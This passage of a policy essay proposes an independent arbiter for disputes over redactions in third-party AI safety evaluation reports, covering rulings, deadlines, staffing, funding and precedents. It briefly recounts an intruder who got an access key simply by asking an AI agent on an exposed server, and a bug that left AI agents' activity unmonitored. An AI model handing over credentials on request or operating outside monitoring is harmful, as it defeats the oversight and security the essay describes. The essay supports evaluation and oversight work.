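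The panel doesn't need an exact value for H to decide between them. At a 40% chance of harm, the break-even value is 30, so the panel only has to decide whether the harm to the company would be more than one and a half times as bad as the loss to readers.

It may be able to avoid even that by using a range instead of the exact figure. Suppose a range would cut the chance of harm to 5% and reduce the figure's value to readers by a fifth, or 4. Readers lose that value only in the 60% of cases where the exact figure would have been harmless, so their expected loss is 2.4. The table adds the remaining risk to the developer.

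| Ruling | Expected cost if H = 10 | Expected cost if H = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Release the exact figure | 4 | 24 |
| Withhold it | 12 | 12 |
| Publish a range | 2.9 | 5.4 |

The range is the best choice under either side's valuations. That might not hold with other numbers, but a panel that looks for substitute wording first will have fewer arguments about H.

### Why people disagree about H and V

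A developer counts any loss of its lead over competitors as a harm, but part of that loss is a gain for others, and customers may benefit from the competition. If faster AI development is dangerous, though, speeding up rivals, which White cited to justify Anthropic's redactions, harms the public as well as Anthropic. People will disagree about the size of that harm, depending on how much they fear rapid progress and whether they trust Anthropic more than its rivals. A contract that lists which harms count can't settle that disagreement.

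H also falls over time. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continues, the computing power needed would fall to an eighth of today's level in two years, and many of today's training secrets would be obsolete.

People's estimates of V depend on how much they trust evaluators. Cotra's case for open evidence implies a much higher V than a reader who accepts METR's judgment would choose. A figure may also be worth more while a legislature is drafting a bill than after it has voted.

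Panel members, like output checkers, will tend to be too cautious and so overestimate H. Each member should write down rough values before the discussion starts, so that one confident colleague doesn't set everyone's numbers and someone can check the estimates later.

### The four possible rulings

**Release.** The evaluator may publish the passage as written.

**A range or paraphrase can replace a full redaction.** Anthropic's 2025 pilot report contains an example. Anthropic had redacted its estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) it had used for a new model. METR recommended a summary, and the final report told readers that METR had received the estimate. METR thought the redaction was appropriate, although this estimate and some details about a later model were the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. Readers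 still did not learn the estimate, and a range would have told them more.

A paraphrase can also be accurate but misleading, as Brinsa's comparison of Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed-up suggests. The evaluator should therefore be free to refuse wording it thinks would mislead, leave the passage out and tell readers why.

Ranges need boundaries set in advance. If the panel turns 37% into "32% to 42%", readers will guess the midpoint and be right. If it has already decided to report such figures in 25-point bands, 37% becomes "25% to 50%", and the midpoint is the same for every figure in that band.

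**Delay** suits a flaw the developer can repair or a fact that will soon be public anyway. It ends on a fixed date or when the repair is finished, whichever comes first, and the evaluator can then publish without asking again. Some repairs are quick. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found a bug that had left some activity by Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

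A short delay can be justified even when a permanent redaction isn't. In the commercial figure example, readers might lose 5 from a three-month delay, compared with 20 from a permanent redaction. Even on the evaluator's estimate of H, the threshold would then fall from 67% to 33%, below the 40% chance of harm. The panel should delay the figure if competitors will have no use for it after three months, and release it now if they will still have a use for it.

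If the panel decides to withhold a passage, the report shows a gap in its place, with a note giving the type of harm and the conclusion the passage supported. Anthropic marked each redaction in place in its 2025 report, and METR valued this because readers could be sure the rest of the text was unaffected. The ruling lapses after a year unless the developer shows that the harm is still likely. The panel can also recommend that a regulator or legislature see the passage in confidence, as the Commons committee proposed in its reply to White.

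### The public summary

On day 20 the panel publishes a list of the disputed passages. For each one it gives the type of harm alleged, the ruling, the test that decided it and how the members voted, but none of the disputed information. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disagreements visible in the record of an assessment, and the list should likewise include any passage that the panel failed to reach.

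### A fast route for urgent danger

An evaluator that discovers an urgent danger immediately tells the developer's senior safety official and the responsible public authority, without waiting for the panel. Charnock and colleagues suggest that in the most serious cases a government body could receive a largely unredacted report. The contract would define which cases qualify, who receives the report and what it must still omit.

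The panel decides only what the public may hear in the meantime. Two members rule within 48 hours, and the full panel reviews their decision within the usual 20 days. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale will help a novice make a dangerous pathogen if the request takes a certain form. The two members could let the evaluator warn the public that the safeguard has failed without revealing the form of the request.

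The developer can use the same route if it realises that a passage about to be published would immediately help attackers. The two members can then hold the passage until the full panel has read it.

### If the panel misses the deadline

The default rule determines what happens to a passage if the arbiter has not ruled by day 20. The choice of default affects how both sides behave from the first day.

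| | Undecided passages stay out | Undecided passages come out |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from delay | The developer | The evaluator |
| Likely tactic | Many objections and incomplete files | Long answers and arguments over every substitute |
| Worst result | Important evidence disappears without a ruling | A dangerous detail becomes public because the panel ran out of time |
| Can the panel correct a mistake? | Yes, though perhaps too late to be useful | No |

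Under the current agreements, undecided passages in effect stay unpublished. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues showed that this default doesn't always lead to heavy redaction, but ISCAP's backlog shows that it can become comfortable for whoever is withholding the information.

A default in favour of publication gives the developer a reason to object sparingly and explain its objections well, because an overloaded panel may not rule before the findings are published. This incentive is valuable because the developer controls most of what could slow a case down, including the panel's access to its offices. An evaluator has fewer ways to cause delay, and a page limit on its answers would remove one of them.

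The best default probably depends on the type of harm. The panel has no estimate of p for a passage it hasn't read, so the best guide is its record on similar passages. If it usually upholds 30% of commercial objections and the typical threshold is 50%, an undecided commercial passage should be published. The threshold for dangerous technical details is well below 1%, so those passages should stay withheld while substitute members take over the case, with a second deadline 20 days later. The panel's own sorting on day 6 determines which default applies, so a developer gains nothing by labelling a sales figure as a security risk.

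### An invented case: 60 objections in 20 days

An evaluator delivers a 100-page report, and the developer objects to 60 passages. By day 6 the two sides have agreed on wording for 24 of them. Of the remaining 36, the panel regards 24 as routine, mostly figures and charts, and 12 as hard. The panel's hours might look like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Three members read the report, 4 hours each | 12 |
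| Two members review each of 24 routine passages, 30 minutes each | 24 |
| Three members review each of 12 hard passages, 2 hours each | 72 |
| One member writes the reasons for each of 36 rulings, 30 minutes each | 18 |
| Checks for leaks, and the public summary | 10 |
| **Total** | **136** |

That is about 45 hours per member, or just under four hours a day over the 12 working days from day 7 to day 18, so three people working half-time could meet the deadline. The hard passages take more than half the total. If each needed four hours per member instead of two, the case would take 208 hours and each member would work nearly six hours a day.

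The panel releases 14 passages, replaces 12 with a range or paraphrase, delays four and withholds six. Readers get most of the disputed evidence in some form within a month of the developer's objections.

If the arbiter serves four developers, each with a similar report every quarter, the work comes to 544 hours a quarter. If the three members can each give 13 eight-hour days in that time, they have 312 hours, enough for 57% of the work.

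What happens to the rest depends on the default. If undecided passages are published, no backlog builds up, but about two-fifths of the work never gets done and the public sees passages that no panel member has judged. If they are withheld, the panel falls another 232 hours behind every quarter. After a year the backlog is 928 hours, and a new case would wait about nine months for the panel to work through it. By then the same developer would have had three more reports.

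A panel with enough hours over the whole quarter would still fall short if all four reports arrived in the same week. Three people working seven hours a day for 12 days have 252 hours, so the arbiter would need three panels. If the developers staggered their reports about 16 working days apart, one half-time panel could handle all four. Reports every six months, the interval in the US bill that Kalkar and colleagues describe, would average 272 hours a quarter, which even the smaller panel could just manage. Cases should also go faster once the panel has settled common disputes, such as how to publish figures for computing power.

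### How the procedure could go wrong

A developer could overwhelm the panel with objections. If the invented developer had filed 200 objections instead of 60, with the same proportions settled and hard, the case would have taken 402 hours. The panel could rule once on passages that raise the same issue. It could also read a random sample of the commercial objections and, if nearly all of them fail, reject the rest, except for a few that the developer chooses to defend. It should never bulk-reject objections about possible dangers. A high number of objections that mostly fail is a much better sign of bad faith than a high number alone, which may only mean that the report was based on deeper access and so contains more secrets.

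Even a modest delay can make a finding obsolete. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2. The observations dated from 23 September, and METR's fuller assessment of Anthropic had superseded them four days before the summary came out. Nothing suggests that a dispute caused this delay. A sign of harmful delay is that passages come out only after the developer has replaced the model they describe.

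Passages that are harmless on their own may reveal a secret when a reader combines them. Suppose a report states that a research team runs 40 experiments a week, that each uses 500 chips for 84 hours, and that the team has a fifth of the company's chips. The experiments use an average of 10,000 chips at a time, so a reader who assumes the team leaves none idle can estimate that the company has about 50,000. Technical details can combine in less obvious ways. Bucknall and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can help outsiders infer its internal design.

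Before the rulings go out, someone should try to reconstruct every withheld figure from the final text and earlier reports. No check will catch every combination of facts that reveals a withheld figure, as statistical offices have found with small counts. A developer could also exploit this problem by objecting to almost any fact on the grounds that it might help reveal such a figure. The developer should have to show the panel how the figure could be calculated.

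A ruling can itself reveal the secret it protects. If the panel wrote that it had withheld a passage because it showed how the company managed without human-written training data, the ruling would give away most of the secret. METR had the same difficulty in describing some of Anthropic's November redactions. The panel can choose its public reasons from a short list of standard phrases and keep the full reasons in the sealed store. On day 19 the developer may object that a draft ruling reveals a secret, but it may not reargue the case. Later parties can learn very little from standard phrases, so the panel should publish its full reasons once the secret has expired.

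Evaluators can cheat too, by exaggerating how essential a passage is, which raises V and with it the threshold. In the commercial figure example, doubling V from 20 to 40 would raise the developer's threshold from 25% to 40%, enough to turn a clear loss for the evaluator into a tie. An evaluator that calls almost every passage essential is probably exaggerating, especially if the fresh reader sees little difference with those passages removed. Asking evaluators to rank their disputed passages would help, because they can't put all of them first.

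Failures are hardest to detect when no passage is disputed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to assess in the Anthropic report it reviewed, though METR also drew on evidence from outside that report. An evaluator can likewise leave awkward evidence out of its draft to avoid a fight. A sharp fall in objections might therefore mean that developers have become more open or evaluators more timid. Evaluators could help by stating how many passages they left out because they expected an objection.

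### Statistics the arbiter should publish

| Figure | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|
| Objections per 100 pages, by developer and type of harm, with the share that failed | Mass objections |
| Objections that the panel moved to a different category | Misleading labels |
| Rulings of each kind, counted in passages and in words | Long deletions hidden among many small releases |
| Median and longest time to a ruling | Overload |
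| Passages decided by default, and in whose favour | A default rule that has replaced the panel |
| Delayed passages published after the developer had replaced the model | Delay until a finding is useless |
| Passages the evaluator called essential, and how many the panel agreed were | Exaggerated importance |
| Withheld passages that were material to a conclusion | Conclusions that readers must take on trust |
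| Secrets that leaked or that outsiders reconstructed | Careless rulings and missed combinations |
| Emergency requests from each side, and how many the full panel confirmed | Misuse of the fast route |

None of these figures has a correct value. A panel that rejects 80% of objections may be biased against developers, or it may be hearing from developers that object to everything. Changes over time and differences between developers will be more informative, but with only a few reports a quarter, it may take a year or two to tell a pattern from chance.

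The arbiter should also check whether its predictions were right. A year after each ruling, people who took no part in it could read a sample of the withheld and released passages. For the withheld passages, they could find out whether the information had since become public and whether it had harmed anyone. For the released ones, they could check whether publication had caused harm. If the panel had put the chance of harm at around 40% for each of 50 released figures and competitors had used only two of them, the panel would have good reason to lower its estimates.

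## Appointing, staffing and funding the arbiter

A panel that rules on redactions within 20 working days needs members who understand frontier AI, computer security and trade secret law, and who gain nothing from ruling either way. Most people who understand frontier AI learned about it at a developer or an evaluator. The arbiter also needs funding that a losing party can't cut off, and members whom both sides accept before anyone knows who will lose.

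### The people who could do the work

The AI specialist on the panel has to judge whether a passage would help a competitor. Suppose a developer objects to a sentence saying that it improved a model by training it on problems an earlier model had written. Rivals that already do this would learn little from the sentence. Someone who left a rival last year would know whether that company does, but would probably still be bound by confidentiality and unable to tell the other members. An academic could explain their reasoning freely, but might mistake a common technique for a valuable secret.

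The security specialist judges whether a passage would help an attacker, and the lawyer judges whether it contains a trade secret. The lawyer would have caught the mislabelled redaction that METR found in Anthropic's sabotage report. Independent lawyers should be easier to find than independent AI specialists, although many large law firms represent technology companies.

Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers. They cite an analysis by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, and similar schools of thought about AI risk. The pool of potential arbiters is smaller still, because people who work for evaluators also have a stake in the disputes.

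Shared opinions matter here because they could lead a whole panel to assign the same values to commercial harm and to what readers lose. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have views and ask only that these views don't decide the result in advance. They also concede that nobody has a good way to detect political or ideological conflicts of interest.

The arbiter could test candidates for bias by giving them all the same 20 invented passages and comparing their rulings. A candidate who withholds or releases nearly everything is a poor choice, whatever opinions they profess. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar proficiency tests for evaluators, borrowed from forensic laboratories, that mix simulated cases into ordinary work so that nobody knows which cases are tests.

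### A standing panel or a roster

A standing panel hears every case. Its members remember what earlier reports revealed, which helps them notice when two facts that are harmless alone would reveal a secret together. They are also more likely to treat similar passages alike. But a panel of three has no one to replace a member who has a conflict of interest.

Suppose each expert has a 25% chance of a conflict in a given case. All three members of a standing panel would be free to sit in only 42% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A roster of twelve, with four people for each of the three skills, could supply a full panel in about 99% of cases. If the chance of a conflict is 50%, the figures fall to 13% and 82%. This assumes that conflicts are unrelated, but several of the AI specialists may have worked for the same developer, so a real roster would do somewhat worse.

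A roster can also limit how many companies' secrets one person knows. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the organisation's access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. Developers worry more about one person holding several companies' secrets than about one organisation doing so, which is why the autumn negotiations covered a ban on working inside two companies at once.

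Four AI specialists and four security specialists would be enough to give each of four developers its own pair. At 45 hours a case and four cases a year, one for each report, each specialist would work about 180 hours a year, which a professor could fit around a full-time job. But there would be no substitute for anyone who fell ill, and a pair that visited the same offices every quarter might grow friendly with the staff.

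The best panel would probably combine a permanent chair, such as a retired judge, with two technical members from the roster. The chair would sit on every case to keep the rulings consistent, while the technical members would change developers every two years. The chair would learn some secrets from every developer, but would be much less able than an AI researcher to use them.

### Shares, jobs and free computing

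Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that also covers immediate family.

The arbiter's conflict-of-interest rule should also cover a developer's competitors, because the panel's rulings affect them too. If the panel releases a training method from Anthropic, a member with OpenAI shares could profit, so members should hold no direct stake in any frontier developer. An ordinary index fund seems acceptable, since one ruling would hardly change its value. Former employees of a private developer may own shares they can't easily sell, and they should not join the panel until they have disposed of those shares.

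Past employment is harder to regulate because the experience that qualifies people to serve also gives them a conflict of interest. A long gap after leaving a job makes members more independent but less informed, because training methods go out of date quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to have members wait two years before ruling on a former employer and one year before ruling on anyone else. The same waiting periods should apply to former employees of evaluators.

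A possible future job may influence members more than a past one. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to please it now. The arbiter could forbid members to work for any developer or evaluator for a year after their last case, but California, where several leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from taking a job. It would be simpler to require members to report any approach from an employer immediately and withdraw from cases involving that employer. The public record should also show who left the panel and where they went.

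University researchers can have a conflict of interest that a rule about shares would miss. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies an evaluator's resources by whether the provider can withdraw them at will. By this test, a philanthropic grant belongs to the evaluator for as long as it lasts, but free computing credits from a company belong to the evaluator only partly. A professor whose laboratory runs on credits from Google depends on Google even without owning its shares. The same test applies to donors. If one foundation pays for both METR and the arbiter, developers will reasonably ask whether the arbiter is free to rule against METR.

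Kalkar and colleagues would also bar verification organisations from selling advice to the companies they assess, just as US law bars financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services. A panel member who advises a developer on what to redact should not later rule on that developer's redactions.

### Why the arbiter would be a target

Background checks can reveal debts, undisclosed employers or a history of leaking, but they won't protect the arbiter from outsiders. Organisations that developers trust can expect attacks like the two on METR in 2026.

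In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the server's AI-written software silently switched off the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An intruder asked an agent on the server for its access key and got it (METR, 2026). Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own experiments use a lot of credits and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free, with no spending limit.

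The second attack, in May, was more deliberate. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, a bug in a public website made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had stored there by mistake. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR believes the attackers probed this part of the site but didn't find the bug.

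METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems and hired a security lead. The attacks are good evidence that access to AI models attracts thieves, but weaker evidence that anyone is seeking redacted passages, since the March intruder wanted free computing and the May group probably wanted models. An arbiter would have no models to steal, but a rival company or a foreign intelligence service might value its files more highly than METR's, because the arbiter's would contain only the disputed passages that a developer most wanted to hide.

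The cheapest way for the arbiter to protect confidential material is to hold very little of it. If members read passages at the developer's offices and leave their notes there, someone who broke into the arbiter's computers would find only schedules, correspondence and draft summaries. Even these can reveal confidential information. METR warns its staff that the name of a meeting on a shared calendar can give away a secret, and so can confirming that METR does *not* have access to a particular model. It refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's outputs, and trains new employees with mock questioning.

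An arbiter could copy most of this. It should also forbid members from betting on AI prediction markets, which METR also lists as a risk, and from using their own devices for casework. The rules have to cover everyone, because the March attack began with a researcher who had no secrets to protect.

### Who can cut off the money?

Whoever pays the arbiter will sometimes lose a case, and the arbiter is safer if the loser can't respond by stopping its income.

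| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees per case | Either side, by not bringing cases | A small evaluator may be unable to pay |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Each developer, for its own share | The largest contributor has the most influence |
| Compulsory levy on developers | The legislature, by changing the law | Needs a law first |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the donor has paid | Requires a very large gift |
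| Public funding | The government or legislature | Politics, hiring limits and pay caps |

Per-case fees are normal in private arbitration, where the two sides often have similar resources. Here they would discourage the evaluator from bringing a dispute, and it already has reasons not to complain. The developer could pay the whole fee, as platforms do for mediation under the EU's Digital Services Act, but a panel that depended on this income would want developers to keep agreeing to use it.

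Kalkar and colleagues recall that banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, and before the 2008 financial crisis many securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings. A developer that could choose its arbiter case by case would have the same opportunity.

Their own proposal is a compulsory fund for evaluations, paid for by AI companies and run by an administrator that the companies don't control. They model it partly on the fees that pay for the US audit regulator and for reviews of new drugs. A protected reserve within the fund would pay for panels that review disputed findings, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that spending. An arbiter for redactions could draw on the same reserve, although no such fund exists yet.

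When Anthropic hired Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, it said that it would pay for the work directly but that the money should come from pooled or government sources, as Stanciuc reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is also an Anthropic customer and has deployed its programming tool, Claude Code, more widely than any other customer.

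An arbiter with a staff of five could not survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas Accenture, which earns tens of billions of dollars a year, could. Direct payment from Anthropic is therefore a greater danger to the arbiter than to Accenture, the evaluator it would be judging.

### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has tried to pay for an independent body without controlling it. Its Oversight Board hears appeals over posts that Facebook and Instagram have removed or left up. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts, but the Board's policy recommendations are advisory.

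Meta puts the money into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back what it has paid. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust began with $130 million to cover six years. A company owned by the trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and trustees who serve fixed terms must agree before one can be ended early. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member for an unwelcome ruling.

Meta can still decide whether to refill the trust that funds its Oversight Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 it added $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the payment secured the Board's operations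 through 2028, but did not give the amount. If the whole $13 million is for 2028, the Board will have less than half its earlier annual minimum that year.

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* gives a bleaker account, based on unnamed sources. Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might pay nothing after that. The Board's staff expected layoffs. Meta had also been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board, which can weaken an arbiter even when it is well funded.

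The sources said that Meta wanted to save money for AI infrastructure and was handing more moderation to automated systems, not that it was punishing the Board for its decisions. For anyone designing an arbiter, this is more worrying than punishment, because it means a body can lose its income without having offended anybody.

An AI arbiter could improve on this trust by having several developers fund it, so that it could continue if one left. Platformer describes one option in which the Board's trust would create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The developers could also pay five years ahead, with each annual payment covering the fifth year after it. If every developer then stopped paying, the arbiter could still finish its cases and look for other funders.

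### An illustrative budget

The workload in the budget below comes from the invented case in the previous section, in which 60 objections took 136 hours. Four developers with quarterly reports would produce 16 such cases a year. The five permanent employees are a director, a lawyer, a security lead and two case managers. The prices are assumptions, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
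|---|---|---|
| Panel work | 16 cases × 136 hours × $400 | $870,000 |
| Readers who test whether a passage is material | 16 cases × 15 hours × $300 | $70,000 |
| Travel to developers' offices | 16 cases × 3 people × $5,000 | $240,000 |
| Training and practice cases | 12 roster members × 40 hours × $400 | $190,000 |
| Permanent staff | 5 people × $250,000, including benefits | $1,250,000 |
| Security tests, equipment and vetting | Lump sum | $500,000 |
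| Insurance and legal costs | Lump sum | $500,000 |
| Office, accounts and outside review of old rulings | Lump sum | $300,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,920,000** |

This comes to $245,000 a case. About $74,000 of that is for the first three items, the only ones that depend on the number of cases. The other 70% of the budget pays for keeping the arbiter ready, however many cases it hears. If it heard four cases a year instead of 16, each would cost about $760,000. Per-case fees would therefore be a poor way to fund the arbiter, particularly since the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Commission and ISCAP's insider challenges suggest that cases may be rare.

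In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that METR could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work. The arbiter would cost roughly a quarter of that $15 million total. A donor could reasonably prefer to fund more evaluation, since an arbiter is useless without findings to argue about. Donors have since become more generous, with $71 million in new commitments to METR, but an arbiter funded by METR's donors would have the conflict described above.

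Developers could afford the arbiter more easily. Four developers splitting the cost equally would each pay $980,000 a year, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in California's law. Paying for five years in advance would take $19.6 million. A permanent endowment would need to be about $98 million if the arbiter spent 4% of it each year.

Starting smaller would be sensible. With two employees, four cases, half as much spending on training, security and insurance, and $100,000 for the office, the arbiter would cost about $1.5 million a year. It could add staff if its caseload grew.

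### A government body

A government could give an arbiter authority that a contract cannot. It can compel a developer to hand over a document, punish leaks as crimes and grant the security clearances that members would need to read classified passages. It could also easily pay the arbiter's whole budget. But Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing AI verifiers need not belong to the state, and that it may be wise to protect the body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government pay caps. They point to ABET, a nonprofit that accredits US engineering degrees using published criteria and formal appeals.

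A government's own interest in the findings is a bigger problem than its pay scales. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). An evaluator's finding about any of these models might suggest that officials overreacted or let the models return too soon. If officials ruled on whether to publish that finding, they would be judging evidence about their own decision.

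The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. There may be good security reasons for some of that secrecy, but an administration that won't explain how it tests models would find it hard to persuade the public that a developer's redactions are justified.

Other governments have conflicts too. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise and clearances, but it evaluates models itself and relies on developers for access. Legislators have more reason to want disclosure, as the Commons committee's letters to Anthropic show, but they may also want damaging headlines.

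ISCAP reduces this problem by including departments with different interests, but they all answer to the same President. For AI disputes, a government would do better to support the arbiter without choosing its voting members. It could pass the law that makes rulings binding, collect a levy, and lend a cleared official to advise on passages that involve national security.

### An industry body

Developers could appoint the arbiter through a trade association such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Developers could set up such an arbiter quickly and would trust its security, and the arbiter could draw on engineers who know what competitors already do.

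But evaluators would be taking their complaints about a developer to arbiters whom developers had chosen. Competing developers would not always protect one another, since OpenAI might welcome the release of Anthropic's secrets. They still share an interest in broad redaction rights, because each will be evaluated in turn. A ruling for the developer would convince hardly anyone outside the industry, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an independent arbiter.

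The AI Evaluator Forum would have the opposite bias. It makes more sense for both organisations to propose candidates and check each other's, and for somebody else to make the final choice.

### Universities and "independence by permission"

University researchers have secure jobs, and many have reputations they would not risk for one ruling. Social scientists have tried to use this independence to make a technology company more open, but the results were disappointing.

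Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched Social Science One in 2018 to give researchers access to Facebook's data. They had noticed that a company will rarely let outsiders both see everything and publish whatever they like, so they gave these rights to two separate groups. A commission of senior academics would learn what data Facebook had, sign confidentiality agreements and give up the right to publish from it. Other researchers would apply to use selected data and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the research, so Facebook had no control over the money.

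Like the commission, an AI arbiter would be a trusted group that sees the secrets but publishes none of them. Social Science One's weakness was that it still relied on Facebook to deliver the data. The company promised a large dataset on the links people shared, then spent more than a year working out how to release it without violating users' privacy. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw unless the data arrived by the end of September. Facebook released a version in February 2020, with random noise added to protect individuals. In 2021 researchers learned that the company had accidentally left out about half of its US users, which cast doubt on some of their work.

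Privacy law gave Facebook a reason for caution, and the omission appears to have been a mistake. But the academics' reputations and the foundations' money could not make the company move faster or reveal an error that only it could see. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI evaluation across twelve African projects and three international testing exercises. Groups that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing, data and model access it depended on never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from how the researchers define independence, but it suggests that a panel of eminent professors would need a contractual right to see the disputed passages.

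Meta, then called Facebook, tried a closer partnership for the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had both worked with Social Science One, led a team of outside academics studying how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over their papers' conclusions. The company could object only on legal or privacy grounds. On paper, these terms were better than those most AI evaluators have today.

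The project also had an independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the collaboration and published his assessment in *Science* in 2023, alongside the first results. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think the partnership should be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta's employees handled the raw data and ran the analyses. The academics could ask for anything they thought of, but they relied on Meta's staff to know what existed, and the company shaped the agenda through what it was willing to do.

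Wagner had no power to change any of this. His report was valuable because he could separate two questions that outsiders tend to merge: whether the results were honest and whether the researchers were free. The same distinction applies to METR, which likewise needed permission for its work at Anthropic.

A university consortium would be a good source of panel members, but an arbiter it appointed would likewise have little power unless developers had already signed away the right to refuse. Universities also accept research money and computing credits from AI companies, so the consortium would have to check its member institutions for conflicts as well as their professors.

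### A panel named by both sides

In ordinary arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. This is quick and gives both sides someone they trust. But the two they name may act like advocates, leaving the third to decide alone. An evaluator that wants the developer to invite it back might also accept whomever the developer prefers.

Another common method avoids some of these problems. A neutral institution sends both sides the same list of candidates. Each side strikes a limited number of names and ranks the rest, and the institution appoints the people with the best combined ranking. For AI disputes, groups of developers and evaluators could do this once to create the whole roster, before any particular report existed. Neither side would know whose case a candidate would hear, so both would have reason to prefer competent people to friendly ones.

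The arbiter would then draw members at random for each case from those without a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies challenge an evaluator for a documented conflict or missing qualification, but not pick a replacement. The same rule would work here. Companies would have a day to object, and the chair would decide. Members could serve a single five-year term, so that nobody would need a developer's support for reappointment.

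An established arbitration institution could manage the lists, and a small board of trustees could hold the money and dismiss members only for misconduct. The trustees should include people from outside AI, because the public has an interest in the outcome but takes no part in the negotiation. Of the four arrangements, this one depends least on the goodwill of any single organisation. It is also the slowest to set up, and developers and evaluators would have to agree on many things before the first case.

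### Accepting a ruling against one's own interest

A developer will find it easier to accept a ruling against it if its rivals face the same rule. For example, publishing the share of its computing power that goes to automated research would harm Anthropic's competitive position less if OpenAI had to publish the same figure. The first developer to sign is therefore at a disadvantage. Its contract could make rulings on commercial secrets advisory until a second developer joins, and binding from then on.

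The developer also needs to believe that the panel understood the risk. It should be able to explain its objection to an expert in person, and to read the panel's full reasons in private even when the public sees only a standard phrase. A developer that loses to a panel without an AI specialist will blame the panel, but if it loses after a careful hearing, it can tell its shareholders that it followed a fair procedure.

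Evaluators will watch how often the arbiter rules against the companies that finance it. The Oversight Board's record is mildly encouraging. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the Board made more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them, although they are generally not binding. But the figure counts easy changes together with difficult ones, and a board that wants to be effective may avoid recommending what the company is sure to reject. An arbiter of AI evaluation disputes could report separately on the rulings its funders resisted most.

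The public is harder to convince, because it can't read the withheld passages. Kalkar and colleagues report that 56% of Americans polled by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, trusted independent experts to develop AI safeguards. That shows some goodwill toward independent experts, but it is weak evidence of how people would react to a specific decision to keep something secret.

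A dispute over air pollution suggests a better approach. In 1993 a Harvard study of six US cities linked fine particles in the air to premature death. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard instead gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund. Its independent team reanalysed the data and in 2000 largely confirmed the findings.

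The regulator and the regulated industry both funded the institute, so neither could easily dismiss the result as bought. The result settled the matter for many scientists, but in 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data. A trusted intermediary can narrow a dispute about secret evidence, but people with a strong interest in the answer may keep asking to see the evidence themselves.

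The arbiter could publish its accounts, its members' declared interests and every dissenting vote, so that sceptics don't have to take its word. The trustees could also choose a rapporteur like Wagner to sit in on cases and report each year on whether the developers cooperated and whether the panel was fair. The rapporteur would be free to publish.

The arbiter would still have no track record before its first case. It could build a modest one by issuing non-binding rulings on redactions from old reports, with the developers' permission. Some passages that Anthropic removed in 2025, for example, have probably lost most of their commercial value. The panel could keep its rulings sealed until both sides had given their own opinions on each passage. Both sides could then see how often the panel agreed with them, and how well it explained any disagreement, before deciding whether to sign.
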